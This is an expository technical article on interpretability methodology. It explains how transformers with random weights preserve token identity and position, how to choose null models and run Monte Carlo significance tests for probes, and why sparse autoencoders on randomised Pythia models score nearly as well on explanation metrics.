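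Even after training, causal attention provides less position information than a full set of position embeddings. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained networks on data in which position mattered at the beginning, the end or both. Networks with sinusoidal or rotary encodings learned the bias at either end. Networks with only a causal mask learned it only at the beginning, where the number of visible tokens changes fastest in relative terms.

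### The adjacency pattern

The averages at positions 99 and 100 share 99 tokens, so they should point in nearly the same direction. For independent vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions $s$ and $t$, with $s < t$, is $\sqrt{s/t}$. That gives 0.995 for positions 99 and 100, 0.71 for 50 and 100, and 0.1 for 1 and 100. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, call this greater similarity between nearby positions the adjacency pattern.

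They measure it with an adjacency score. For the token at position $k$, take its cosine similarity $C_{ki}$ with every position $i$ up to $k$, and count how often the nearer of two positions is the more similar:

$$P_k = \frac{\#\{(i,j) : i < j \le k,\; C_{ki} < C_{kj}\}}{\binom{k}{2}}.$$

The score for a text is the average over all $k$. A perfect ordering gives 1, and unrelated vectors give about 0.5.

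Zuo and colleagues scored small six-layer transformers without position embeddings, before and after training them on four tasks with digits that depend on order. In one, the network has to reverse a string of up to 16 digits. They also scored how well the variance of the activations orders the positions, so the two signals can be compared on this task:

| Reversal task | Embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
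|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, untrained | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Similarity, trained | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Variance, untrained | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Variance, trained | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

A single layer of random causal attention raises the score from chance to nearly perfect, and training then lowers it in the later layers. The other three tasks gave the same result. So if a trained model's activations are neatly ordered by position, they were ordered even more neatly before training. Transformers with ordinary bidirectional attention did not show this ordering before or after training.

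The pattern depends on the scale of the random weights. Scores after the first attention layer were 0.97 or higher with a standard deviation of 0.002 or 0.02, but fell to between 0.55 and 0.73 at 0.2. Larger weights concentrate attention on a few tokens, so neighbouring averages no longer overlap. Shifting the mean of the weights from 0 to 8 also destroyed the pattern from the second layer on. (Zuo and colleagues write that a mean of 4 already breaks it, but the scores they list for 4 are all 0.95 or more.) Neither a standard deviation of 0.2 nor a mean of 8 is a usual setting.

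Zuo and colleagues trained probes on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on the digits 0 to 4. On untrained networks, probes given the activations did badly, while probes given only each activation's cosine similarity to the one at the last position did reasonably well. Zuo and colleagues conclude that an untrained network holds relative but not absolute position. This seems to contradict the results of Chi and colleagues, but the difference may come from the inputs. Chi and colleagues drew new random vectors throughout, so their probe had to rely on something general like variance. A probe trained on five digits can instead learn the directions of those digits and fail on new ones.

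The adjacency pattern is also of limited use to an ordinary probe, because the probe sees one activation at a time and the direction of the average depends on the words in the text. Explicit position embeddings make position easier to probe, because the average at position $t$ then also includes the average of the first $t$ rows of the position table, which is the same in every text. Neighbouring averages of rows are similar by the same $\sqrt{s/t}$ formula, so one layer of random attention turns even a table of unrelated random rows into a smooth path through activation space.

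Zuo and colleagues don't think either signal fully explains how trained models keep track of position. Their models solved order-dependent tasks almost perfectly, but probes given either the variance or the cosine similarities still made errors. Variance did particularly badly after training. On a task where the network had to work out how a sequence had been reordered, the score for variance in the last layer fell from 0.98 to 0.43. The researchers also caution that they tested small networks on synthetic data.

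### Rotary models

The same architectural effects occur in models with rotary embeddings. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much absolute position improves a prediction of attention that already uses the distance between tokens, using trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of variance explained rose by 0.30 for the first five positions, 0.08 for the next seven, and 0.003 beyond position 200. The average improvement in a smaller Llama was almost the same on random tokens as on natural text, which suggests that the content of the text isn't the source of the effect.

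Ruscio and colleagues trace much of the effect to softmax, which divides each token's score by a total over all visible tokens. That total has more terms later in the text. With random weights, the previous token gets about half of the attention at position 2 and about a hundredth at position 100. When they removed the causal mask, the effect dropped to 9–35% of its original size.

They attribute part of the remainder to the first token. It can attend only to itself, so its activation at every layer depends on that token alone. Llama and Mistral start every text with the same marker, and its activation at each layer was identical across eight prompts. This follows from the causal mask, so it would hold with random weights too.

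### Positional latents

Sparse autoencoders also find position. The cleanest case is GPT-2 small before its first layer, where each activation is a token embedding plus a position embedding. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, averaged each latent's firing over the whole vocabulary at every position and took the highest average as its positional score. About 50 of the 24,576 latents were positional. The first few positions had their own latents, while ranges of later positions shared a latent. These latents reflect the trained position embeddings, which are very similar at neighbouring positions.

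At layer 8 of the same model, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that the two latents that fire most often in every autoencoder they examined were one that fires more strongly later in the text and one that fires more strongly earlier. The third most frequent marked the first token. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found individual neurons in Meta's OPT models whose firing also depends largely or entirely on position. In the smaller models, sets of these neurons indicate ranges of positions.

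In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found more kinds of positional latents in Gemma 2 2B. For each frequently firing latent, they measured the rank correlation between the activation along its direction and the distance from the start of the text, the last newline and the last full stop. They called a latent positional if a correlation exceeded 0.4 in absolute value. Latents for position within a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while latents for position within the whole text appeared throughout the layers.

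The mechanisms above suggest which of these a random network could also produce:

| Latent fires according to | Could random weights produce it? |
|---|---|
| One particular early position | Yes, if the network adds position embeddings, even random ones |
| A range of neighbouring positions | Before the first layer, only with sinusoidal embeddings; after random attention, with random ones too |
| How far into the text the token is | Yes, through the shrinking variance and an MLP |
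| Whether the token is the first | Yes, since the first token attends only to itself |
| Distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph | Only indirectly, through words that tend to follow a full stop or newline |

Random attention doesn't restart its position count at a full stop. But a latent for capitalised function words would correlate with the distance from the last full stop without tracking it, because words such as "The" and "However" often open sentences. Sun and colleagues have stronger evidence than a correlation for their paragraph latents, which did not respond to newlines that the researchers had inserted only as formatting. A random layer cannot distinguish those newlines from real paragraph breaks.

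### Anything that correlates with position

A probe that can read position can also use it to predict features that correlate with it. Titles, bylines and dates cluster at the start of documents, so a probe for "this token belongs to a title" can beat chance on an untrained network by picking out early tokens. List order also correlates with position, since the third item always comes after the first. Prompt templates make the problem worse because they put the same element in nearly the same place every time. If a multiple-choice prompt has a fixed layout, a probe that seems to detect "option C" may only be detecting tokens 60 to 70.

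A probe can detect text length in the same way from the last token's activation, since that token's position is the length of the text. Suppose the texts in one class have about 20 tokens and those in the other about 40. For independent vectors with unit variance, the variance of the average is 0.05 in the first class and 0.025 in the second, which a nonlinear probe can easily detect whatever the texts are about. A bidirectional network averages over the whole text at every position, so its variance depends on the text's length but not on position. This dependence on length matters for the studies that compared untrained language models with brain recordings.

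Researchers can estimate how much of a probe's accuracy token position and text length could account for by testing a predictor that uses only those two inputs. They can also place the same passage at different points in longer texts and check whether the probe's output depends on the passage or its position.

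## Which randomised network is the right comparison?

A transformer with random weights carries token identity, word similarity and position into its activations. A researcher who finds a structure in a trained network can therefore look for the same structure in a random one. The random network could be entirely untrained, have random layers on top of trained embeddings, or have a single random block among trained ones. Each keeps a different part of the trained network, so the same finding can look learned when compared with one and not with another.

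### The saliency tests of 2018

The comparison became popular in research on image classifiers. A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most to a classifier's decision, and researchers had mostly judged such maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps from a trained network with maps from the same network after they had randomised its weights, either from the top layer down or one layer at a time. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The plain gradient, which measures how much the class score changes when a pixel changes, gave very different maps for the altered networks. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, gave nearly the same maps whatever the weights were, and these maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

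Later work kept the idea but revised several of the conclusions. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, replied to an early version of the original paper. They showed that integrated gradients had looked insensitive to the weights because the analysis ignored signs and counted black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical handwritten-digit image is black, and the method always gives those pixels zero importance, so any two maps agree there. With the signs kept, the correlation between the trained and randomised networks' maps fell to zero. With absolute values, it levelled off at about 0.4 even without the black pixels, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image and both maps share the image. The input alone can therefore keep a similarity score well above zero.

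In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) found that the test's result also depends on the images. In standard datasets a single object dominates the image, and a random network's map may highlight it too. When they built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed the test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two independent noise maps never resemble each other. They also noted that randomising from the top leaves the trained lower layers in place, and advised against ranking methods by this test. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two changes to the test. One averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the input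 before comparing them, and the other measures how much more complex the maps become after the whole network is randomised.

These tests evaluated saliency methods, on the principle that a good one should give different maps for different networks. Research on activations uses the same comparison to evaluate a finding about one network. The order of randomisation matters even more here, because activations at layer 10 don't depend on the layers above. Randomising from the top down wouldn't affect them until it reached layer 10.

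### Eight null models

Heap and colleagues compared trained Pythia models with three kinds of randomised network and a control that scrambles the embeddings. *Dead Salmons* adds single-block randomisation, random rotations, partly trained checkpoints and shuffled labels.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation checkpoint: the network before its first training step | Architecture, input text, one fixed random vector per token | Everything training contributed, including word similarity and the scale of the weights | Did training contribute at all? |
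| All weights redrawn with the trained mean and variance | The same, plus the scale of each trained matrix | The trained arrangement of the weights, including word similarity | Does the structure need more than weights of the right size? |
| Layers redrawn, trained embeddings kept | Token identity, word similarity, weight scale | What the trained layers do | Is it already in the embeddings, or does it need trained layers? |
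| One block redrawn | All other trained blocks, and whatever the residual stream carries past this one | The trained function of that block | Does it need this block? |
| Random rotation of the activations | All lengths, distances and angles | Alignment with individual units and with the next layer's weights | Does it depend on particular neurons? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Whatever it learned afterwards | When in training does it appear? |
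| Shuffled labels | All the activations | The link between each activation and its label | Could the probe score this well by fitting noise? |
| Fresh random embedding at every occurrence of a token | The trained layers | Token identity and everything that depends on it | Does it need consistent tokens? |

Rotation is a good null for the claim that a single neuron detects months, but not for a linear probe's accuracy, which it leaves unchanged. It multiplies each activation $h$ by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$. If a probe on the original activations has weights $W$, a probe on the rotated activations can learn $WQ^\top$ and give the same outputs, because $Wh = (WQ^\top)(Qh)$.

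Fresh random embeddings are a null for the input, since all the trained layers stay in place. If an analysis still finds nameable structure when "cat" has a different vector each time it appears, the method is probably producing that structure. Heap and colleagues drew these vectors with variance 1, which need not match the scale of the trained embeddings, so the control may change the embeddings' scale as well as their consistency.

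Shuffled labels mean different things in different studies. Adebayo and colleagues trained whole networks on them, whereas probe studies usually shuffle only the probe's training labels. Shuffling only the probe's labels takes less compute, but it leaves the network unchanged, so it can't show that the network learned anything.

### One probe, several conclusions

Suppose the layer-10 probe distinguishes the month "May" from other uses of the word with 91% accuracy on a balanced test set, where guessing gives 50%, and the researcher runs the same analysis on every null. The numbers below are invented.

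| Comparison | Accuracy | Conclusion from this row alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 51% | The signal in the activations is real |
| Fresh random embeddings | 50% | The signal depends on which words are in the text |
| Initialisation checkpoint | 72% | Training added 19 points |
| All weights redrawn, trained scale | 76% | Training added 15 points beyond weight scale |
| Layers redrawn, trained embeddings | 87% | The trained layers added 4 points |
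| Block 10 redrawn | 90% | Block 10 hardly matters |
| Checkpoint after a tenth of training | 90% | The network learned nearly all of this early |
| Rotated activations | 91% | The signal doesn't sit in particular neurons |

The random layers do well here because their attention leaves a trace of earlier words at the position of "May". Trained embeddings help further, since the probe can generalise from "early" to "late", whose vectors are similar.

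A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing or shuffled labels would report a detector for months. A researcher who used the initialisation checkpoint would correctly credit training with 19 points, but most of those come from the embeddings. To test the claim that the layers work out the meaning of "May", the relevant comparison is the network with trained embeddings and random layers, and the gain over that network is 4 points. In general, the null should lack what the claim is about and otherwise be as close to the original as possible.

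This also happens with real data. In *Dead Salmons*, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of a trained BERT, but they did not significantly beat probes on fully randomised copies at any layer.

### A test against many random draws

One random network is only one draw, and another might preserve more or less of the input. *Dead Salmons* therefore proposes a Monte Carlo test. The researcher first chooses a statistic $T$ that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data. The analysis of the trained network gives $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$. The researcher then draws $B$ null networks and repeats the whole analysis on each, including the training of a new probe, which gives $T^{(1)}_{\mathrm{null}}, \dots, T^{(B)}_{\mathrm{null}}$. The $p$-value is

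$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)}_{\mathrm{null}} \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the network under study as one of the draws. If that network were no different from the nulls, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores (ties can only raise $p$), so the chance of $p \le 0.05$ would be at most 5% for any $B$. Without the extra 1, a network that beat all of its nulls would get a $p$-value of zero, however few nulls the researcher had drawn.

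The smallest possible $p$ is $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.048 for $B = 20$ and 0.0099 for $B = 100$. Suppose the 20 nulls with trained embeddings score between 85% and 89% on the "May" task. The trained network's 91% is higher than all of them, so $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$. If one null had reached 92%, $p$ would be $2/21 \approx 0.095$.

Twenty draws are enough for one test at a threshold of 0.05, but not for many tests at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 12 layers, a result at any one layer is significant only if $p \le 0.05/12 \approx 0.0042$. That takes at least 239 draws. Skipping the correction produces the original dead-salmon error. *Dead Salmons* reproduced it by correlating many components of a random BERT's activations with the sentiment of 300 sentences, and some of the correlations passed the uncorrected threshold.

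The test also needs a null that researchers can draw repeatedly. A published initialisation checkpoint is a single network, so it gives $B = 1$ and a $p$-value no lower than 0.5. Researchers can fix this by drawing more networks with the same initialisation recipe. Drawing more partly trained checkpoints requires training the model again from other random seeds, so comparisons with a partly trained checkpoint are usually descriptive.

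The compute needed depends on the method. *Dead Salmons* notes that several nulls, including rotations and single-block redraws, take one forward pass or less. Sparse autoencoders need more, since each draw requires training a separate autoencoder. Heap and colleagues trained each of theirs on 100 million tokens in their main experiments, so 20 draws at one layer would take 2 billion tokens.

### How far above the null?

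A $p$-value from this test depends only on rank. In the "May" example, trained networks with 89.5%, 91% and 99% accuracy would all get 0.048, even though the first beats the best null by only half a point. The researcher therefore also needs to report the size of the gap.

*Dead Salmons* expresses effect sizes as $Z$, in effect the gap between the trained and randomised networks' scores divided by the standard deviation of the null scores. For the probes that predict where places are in Pythia-160m, $Z$ was about 25 in the final layers against networks with trained embeddings and random layers. That is strong evidence of a difference, but $Z$ depends on the spread of the null scores as well as the gap. A gap of 4 points gives $Z = 2$ if the null scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and $Z = 20$ if it is 0.2. Probes with plenty of data can score nearly the same on every random network,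 and then even a trivial gap gives a large $Z$.

The raw gap is easier to interpret. For "May" it is 4 of the 41 points by which the probe beats guessing, or about a tenth. But the other nine tenths don't measure how much of the probe's success comes from input statistics, because trained layers may discard the blurred average of neighbouring words that a random network keeps and work out the sense of "May" in another way. In that case the trained network computes nearly everything the probe reads, even though a probe on a random network would score almost as well. A small gap therefore means that the probe's accuracy is weak evidence of learned computation, not that the trained layers compute nothing.

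### Weights of the wrong size

Training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement, and size alone affects what a random network preserves. In the network that Chi and colleagues analysed, the variance of the attention scores is about 0.008 at initialisation and grows with the fourth power of the weights' standard deviation. With weights five times as large, the variance would be about 4.9, and a score one standard deviation above average would get roughly nine times the attention of an average one. Each position would then hold mostly copies of a few arbitrary tokens instead of a bag of words.

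To avoid this mismatch, Heap and colleagues redrew the weights at random with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. On their autoencoder metrics, these networks came closer to the trained model than the initialisation checkpoint did, especially in the total firing strength of the latents in larger models. They suggest that weight size is the reason but did not test it separately.

Matching the scale has drawbacks too. The scale is a product of training, so the null contains something learned. A Gaussian redraw also spreads the weights' magnitude evenly over each matrix, whereas training may concentrate it in a few rows or directions. The right comparison depends on the purpose. Comparing with the initialisation checkpoint measures the total effect of training, and comparing with the scale-matched network measures how much of that effect depends on the arrangement of the weights.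 If a conclusion holds against only one of the two, the researcher should say which.

### When one random block changes nothing

Networks often tolerate having a single block redrawn, so this test may locate a computation less precisely than it seems to. Binder and colleagues randomised individual layers of an image network with skip connections and found that its class scores still correlated clearly with the originals, because the skip connections carried the signal around the random layer.

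*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) calls a layer "ambient" if the network performs about as well with that layer's weights replaced, and "critical" otherwise. The replacement weights can be a new random draw or the layer's own weights from before training. *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) applied both kinds of replacement to speech-recognition models and describes the new draw as the harder test. Larger models had more ambient layers. In the largest one, several layers could take random weights with little effect on the error rate, and the results hardly varied between draws. The ambient layers were more scattered through the model early in training and separated clearly from the critical ones only later.

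If a structure survives when block 7 is re-randomised, the network may not need block 7 to produce it. This is not evidence that the structure came from the input, because the other blocks are still trained and several of them may do the same computation. If the structure disappears, block 7 may have computed it, or the random block may have added enough noise to hide it from the probe.

### Beating a random network is a low bar

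*Dead Salmons* calls correcting such artifacts a low bar. A significant result shows that the chosen kind of random network rarely does as well as the trained one, but not what the trained network does differently.

For the "May" probe, training might have led the layers to distinguish the month from the verb, or only to keep the preceding word in a separate, readable direction instead of blurring it into an average. In the second case, the probe would find "in" more easily and beat every random network, although no layer had computed the sense of "May". Both networks would pass the test with the same $p$-value. The two cases would be easier to tell apart if the probe were tested on sentences where "in" comes before another use of the word, such as "in may cases" with "many" misspelt, or where the month follows an unusual word.

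Yona and Greenfeld reached a similar view of the saliency tests. A method that ignores the network is useless for explaining it, but both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed on their redesigned images, so the test was no basis for preferring either.

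## What do sparse autoencoders find in a transformer with random weights?

A sparse autoencoder trained on a randomised language model mostly finds tokens, with many latents that each fire on one token or a few. Such latents are easy to explain, so the dictionary as a whole can score about as well for explainability as one from a trained model. Heap and colleagues showed this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each size they compared the trained model with its initialisation checkpoint, a version with all the weights redrawn, a version with only the layers redrawn, and the control that scrambles the embeddings.

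### Five networks, one procedure

They trained a separate autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer of the smaller models, every second layer of Pythia-1b and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9b. All were TopK autoencoders with $k = 32$, which keep the 32 strongest latents for each token's activation and set the rest to zero. Each dictionary had 64 latents per residual stream dimension, or 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, an open collection of web text.

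Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from each autoencoder and used Llama-3.1-70B to write the explanations and then do the fuzzing test. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

At 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained model and all three randomised networks overlap across the layers, while the control stays near 0.5. Scores rise with model size for every network except the control. The randomised networks score relatively low in Pythia-70m, but the gap to the trained model narrows as the models grow. In the smaller models, scores fall from the early layers to the late ones for both trained and randomised networks, but Pythia-1b shows no such overall decline. "Detection", an easier task to set up in which the judge only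 says whether a passage contains a firing token, gave similar results.

Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised networks and often far lower for the control, as measured by the cosine similarity between each activation and its reconstruction and by the share of variance explained. The control's reconstruction errors tended to grow with depth, while those of the other networks shrank. Heap and colleagues suggest that the control is hardest to reconstruct because its inputs are Gaussian noise, which has the least structure of any distribution with a given mean and variance.

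They varied the training setup to see whether the result depended on it. Ten times as much training text made no qualitative difference for Pythia-70m and Pythia-410m, and neither did dictionaries of 16 to 128 latents per dimension for Pythia-160m. On Pythia-1b they also trained very small autoencoders, with two latents per dimension and $k = 4$. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse, yet their explanation scores stayed close to those of the full-sized ones. The score therefore failed to detect that an autoencoder was much worse, just as it failed to detect that a network had been randomised.

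A Monte Carlo test would be expensive here, since one version of Pythia-6.9b took about 70 hours on a single GPU.

### Loss recovered needs a model that predicts something

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how well the language model still works when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. If $L$ is the model's average prediction loss, the share of loss recovered is

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

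where the subscripts say what the next layer receives: zeros, the reconstruction or the original activations. Bricken and colleagues got 79% for their main dictionary of 4,096 latents, which means that the reconstruction cost the model 21% of what it would lose without its MLP layer.

In a randomised network all three losses are very high. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$. To take an invented example, if the losses are 10.84 with zeros, 10.83 with the original activations and 10.82 with the reconstruction, the formula gives 200%, because it divides one chance difference by another. Heap and colleagues plot this metric for all the networks but say that it makes sense only for the trained one. The metric measures how much of a working computation survives the replacement, and a randomised network has no working computation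 to preserve.

### Token distribution entropy

Since the scores did not separate the networks, Heap and colleagues looked at what the latents fire on. They took the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and added up its firing strength for each vocabulary item. Dividing by the total gives shares $p_v$, and the spread of those shares is their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v.$$

A latent that fires on a single vocabulary item has an entropy of 0, and the value grows as the firing spreads over more items. Here are four made-up latents, with the last column dividing $H$ by $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$, the most that 100 different items could give:

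| Latent fires on | $H$ | $H / \ln 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| "vegetables" only | 0 | 0 |
| "black" (90%) and "Black" (10%) | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| The twelve month names equally | 2.48 | 0.54 |
| Sixty different surnames equally | 4.09 | 0.89 |

Heap and colleagues describe the measure without a formula, but they appear to rescale it in some such way. One of their control latents fires on articles, prepositions, nouns and verbs, and has an entropy of 0.556. Without rescaling, even two tokens with equal shares would give 0.69.

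In the trained models, entropy rises from layer to layer, so deeper latents depend less on any single token. In the randomised networks, entropy is lower and does not rise with depth. The control has high entropy throughout because its tokens have no consistent embedding for a latent to detect.

The latents that Heap and colleagues print in full make the contrast easy to see. For Pythia-6.9b they show two randomly sampled latents at each of eight layers, with the entropy and fuzzing score of each. These are the averages over the 16 latents from the trained model and the 16 from its initialisation checkpoint:

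| | Trained, layers 0–12 | Trained, layers 16–28 | Untrained, layers 0–12 | Untrained, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing score | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Entropy | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Across all layers, the scores average 0.85 for the trained model and 0.84 for the untrained one, and the entropies average 0.33 and 0.09. Sixteen latents are too few for precise estimates, but these averages agree with the trends the paper plots from larger samples.

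Across the larger sample for Pythia-6.9b, the randomised networks show a negative correlation between entropy and score, so latents that fire on more different tokens tend to have explanations that score worse. The correlation is weaker in the trained model, which also has latents with high entropy and a high score. These fire on many different tokens, but a short description still predicts where. One such latent, from layer 16, has an entropy of 0.414 and a score of 0.957. Its explanation is about numbers used as identifiers in formal documents, and its passages include street addresses in Austria, Switzerland, Italy and Germany.

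### What the scores reward

Individual latents show why the averages are so close. One latent at layer 28 of the untrained model, with an entropy of 0, fires on the letters "old" in "44-year-old", but also in "Bartholdy" and "Euromold", a trade fair. Its explanation is that it fires on the token "old" indicating age, and this explanation has a fuzzing score of 0.971 even though the latent responds to the letters regardless of meaning.

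Another latent, from layer 16 of the network with all its weights redrawn, fires on the fragment "cou" in French verbs and in "couple". Its explanation is "Polite expressions of gratitude", perhaps because the explaining model was shown "merci beaucoup". The explanation scored 0.946, possibly because a judge that repeatedly sees the same fragment marked can tell which markings belong together without relying on the explanation.

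The test gave a high score to a wrong description of something simple in the random model, but only a middling score to a latent in the trained model whose subject is obvious from its passages. That latent, at layer 28, fires on parts of the name "Procter & Gamble", which is spread over several tokens. The explaining model described short sequences of characters that look like fragments of words, and the score was 0.713.

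Entropy corrects for this only in part. Heap and colleagues say that it is not a direct measure of how abstract a latent is. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents that respond primarily to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose. If a latent fires only on "the", its entropy is 0, even though the network must use the surrounding words to detect that the text is mathematical. The month detector from earlier raises the same problem, because a latent that fires on "May" only when it names a month has the same entropy as one that fires on every "May". A latent with low entropy can therefore still reflect learned computation. High entropy doesn't establish learned computation either, since trained embeddings alone could place the month names close enough together for one latent to cover them all.

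The measure also uses only the passages where a latent fires most strongly, so a latent that fires strongly on one word and weakly on fifty others would count as a single-token latent.

### The one-layer transformer of 2023

Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues as having found that explanation scores do tell a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The 2023 results are more mixed than that. Bricken and colleagues made their randomised network by shuffling the entries of every weight matrix in the trained one, so that the individual numbers stayed the same and only their arrangement changed. They then trained an autoencoder on its MLP activations and ran the same evaluations as for the trained network:

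| Evaluation | Trained network | Randomised network |
|---|---|---|
| Automated score, median of all latents | Lower | Higher |
| Automated score, latents that are not single-token | Higher | Lower, similar to ordinary neurons |
| Human rating | Higher | Lower |
| Predicting which tokens a latent promotes, median | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Across all latents, the automated score favoured the randomised network. This is because the latents fall into two clusters. One consists of single-token latents, such as those for "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Bricken and colleagues counted a latent as single-token if it fired most strongly on the same token in all 20 of its top passages. The randomised network had more of these, and they were purer, since they fired on the same token even when they fired weakly. Latents in the other cluster fired on what looked like arbitrary subsets of recognisable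 contexts, such as computer code or LaTeX, a typesetting language. Bricken and colleagues could not find interpretations of these latents that made much sense.

The human ratings came from one of the researchers, who scored latents without knowing which kind they were. Part of his rubric was whether the tokens that a latent makes more likely fit the description of when it fires. The last row of the table is for a test of that part alone. A language model gets the explanation and judges whether the latent makes a given token more likely. Half of the candidate tokens are drawn at random, so guessing gives 0.5.

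A randomised network can hardly do better than chance on this test. Where a latent fires depends on the text and the weights before it, while the tokens it promotes depend on the weights after it. Training adjusts these two sets of weights together, but shuffling leaves them unrelated, so a latent that fires on "file" promotes arbitrary tokens. The autoencoder's training doesn't use the later weights, so this test is harder to pass by accident than one based on firing alone.

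A common objection to Heap's result is that single-token latents are the easiest to explain. The 2023 data show that they are, but this explains the result without refuting it. If latents that merely name a token get high explanation scores, a high average score can't show that an autoencoder has found anything else. The objection does count against the stronger claim that trained and random networks contain the same features. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training creates a richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens in the data, and the entropy results are consistent with this.

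### Model size and sparse concepts

Heap and colleagues suggest that the gap in scores narrowed as the Pythia models grew because each latent in a larger dictionary accounts for less of the input, which makes it more specific and easier to classify. The dictionary sizes make this plausible. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The dictionary for Pythia-70m has fewer latents than that, while the one for Pythia-6.9b has enough for five per token.

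Dictionary size is probably not the whole explanation, because in the paper's own checks, small autoencoders on Pythia-1b with only 4,096 latents scored about as well as the large ones. The width of the network may matter more. Random embeddings overlap less in higher dimensions, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.044 in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m and 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia-6.9b. Latents for different tokens should therefore interfere with one another less in wider networks, and each should fire more cleanly on its own token. Nobody has tested the effect of width separately from the other things that change with model size.

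The one-layer transformer doesn't fit a simple trend with size, either. Its residual stream had only 128 dimensions, fewer than any Pythia model, yet the randomised version had a higher median score than the trained one. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why. One scored MLP latents by correlation, the other scored residual stream latents by fuzzing, and they randomised the weights differently.

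The other proposed reason is that language is a special case. Heap and colleagues think its concepts are sparse in a way that lines up with its tokens. The concept "serendipitous" comes up rarely, and when it does, a particular word usually marks it. A sparse code for tokens is then a passable code for concepts, and random layers preserve it. For transformers that model chess games, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders for trained networks captured far more meaningful structure than autoencoders for networks with random weights.

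In chess, by contrast, a knight fork is a position in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks may not be rare, but no symbol in the record of a game stands for one. Whether there is a fork depends on where the pieces are, which depends on every move so far. An autoencoder on a random network can still find latents for individual moves, but these carry little information about the position on the board. If this explanation is right, autoencoders on randomised networks should do worst where the interesting properties are hardest to infer from individual tokens. Many properties of text are also hard to infer this way, such as whether an argument is valid or whether a narrator is lying.

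Protein language models would be a good place to check, because they read chains of amino acids and there are only about twenty kinds, which leaves only about twenty single tokens to detect. *InterPLM* (2024) trained autoencoders on ESM2-8M, a small protein model, and built a baseline by shuffling the values within each of the model's weight matrices and bias vectors. It applied the whole procedure to the baseline too, including choosing among six autoencoder settings per layer by how well the latents matched known biological concepts. Picking the best of six autoencoders raises the score by luck alone, so giving only the trained network six tries would unfairly favour it.

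### How far the claim goes

Heap and colleagues argue that a high aggregate explanation score doesn't by itself show that interesting features are present, though they don't say that autoencoders capture nothing in trained transformers beyond what random ones contain. They recommend using the usual metrics but not relying on them alone, routinely running a randomised baseline, and developing measures of abstractness. They note that they used one family of models, one type of text and one model to write explanations. A stronger explaining model might do better on latents like the one for Procter & Gamble, which would raise the trained model's scores more than the random models', because the single-token latents already score near the maximum.

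### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model fully trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder to test whether the usual metrics can establish that an autoencoder has learned a meaningful dictionary. An autoencoder's encoder sets how strongly each latent fires, and its decoder holds the latents' directions. The researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds. The first has random decoder directions that never change. The second can adjust its decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third has a random encoder and learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

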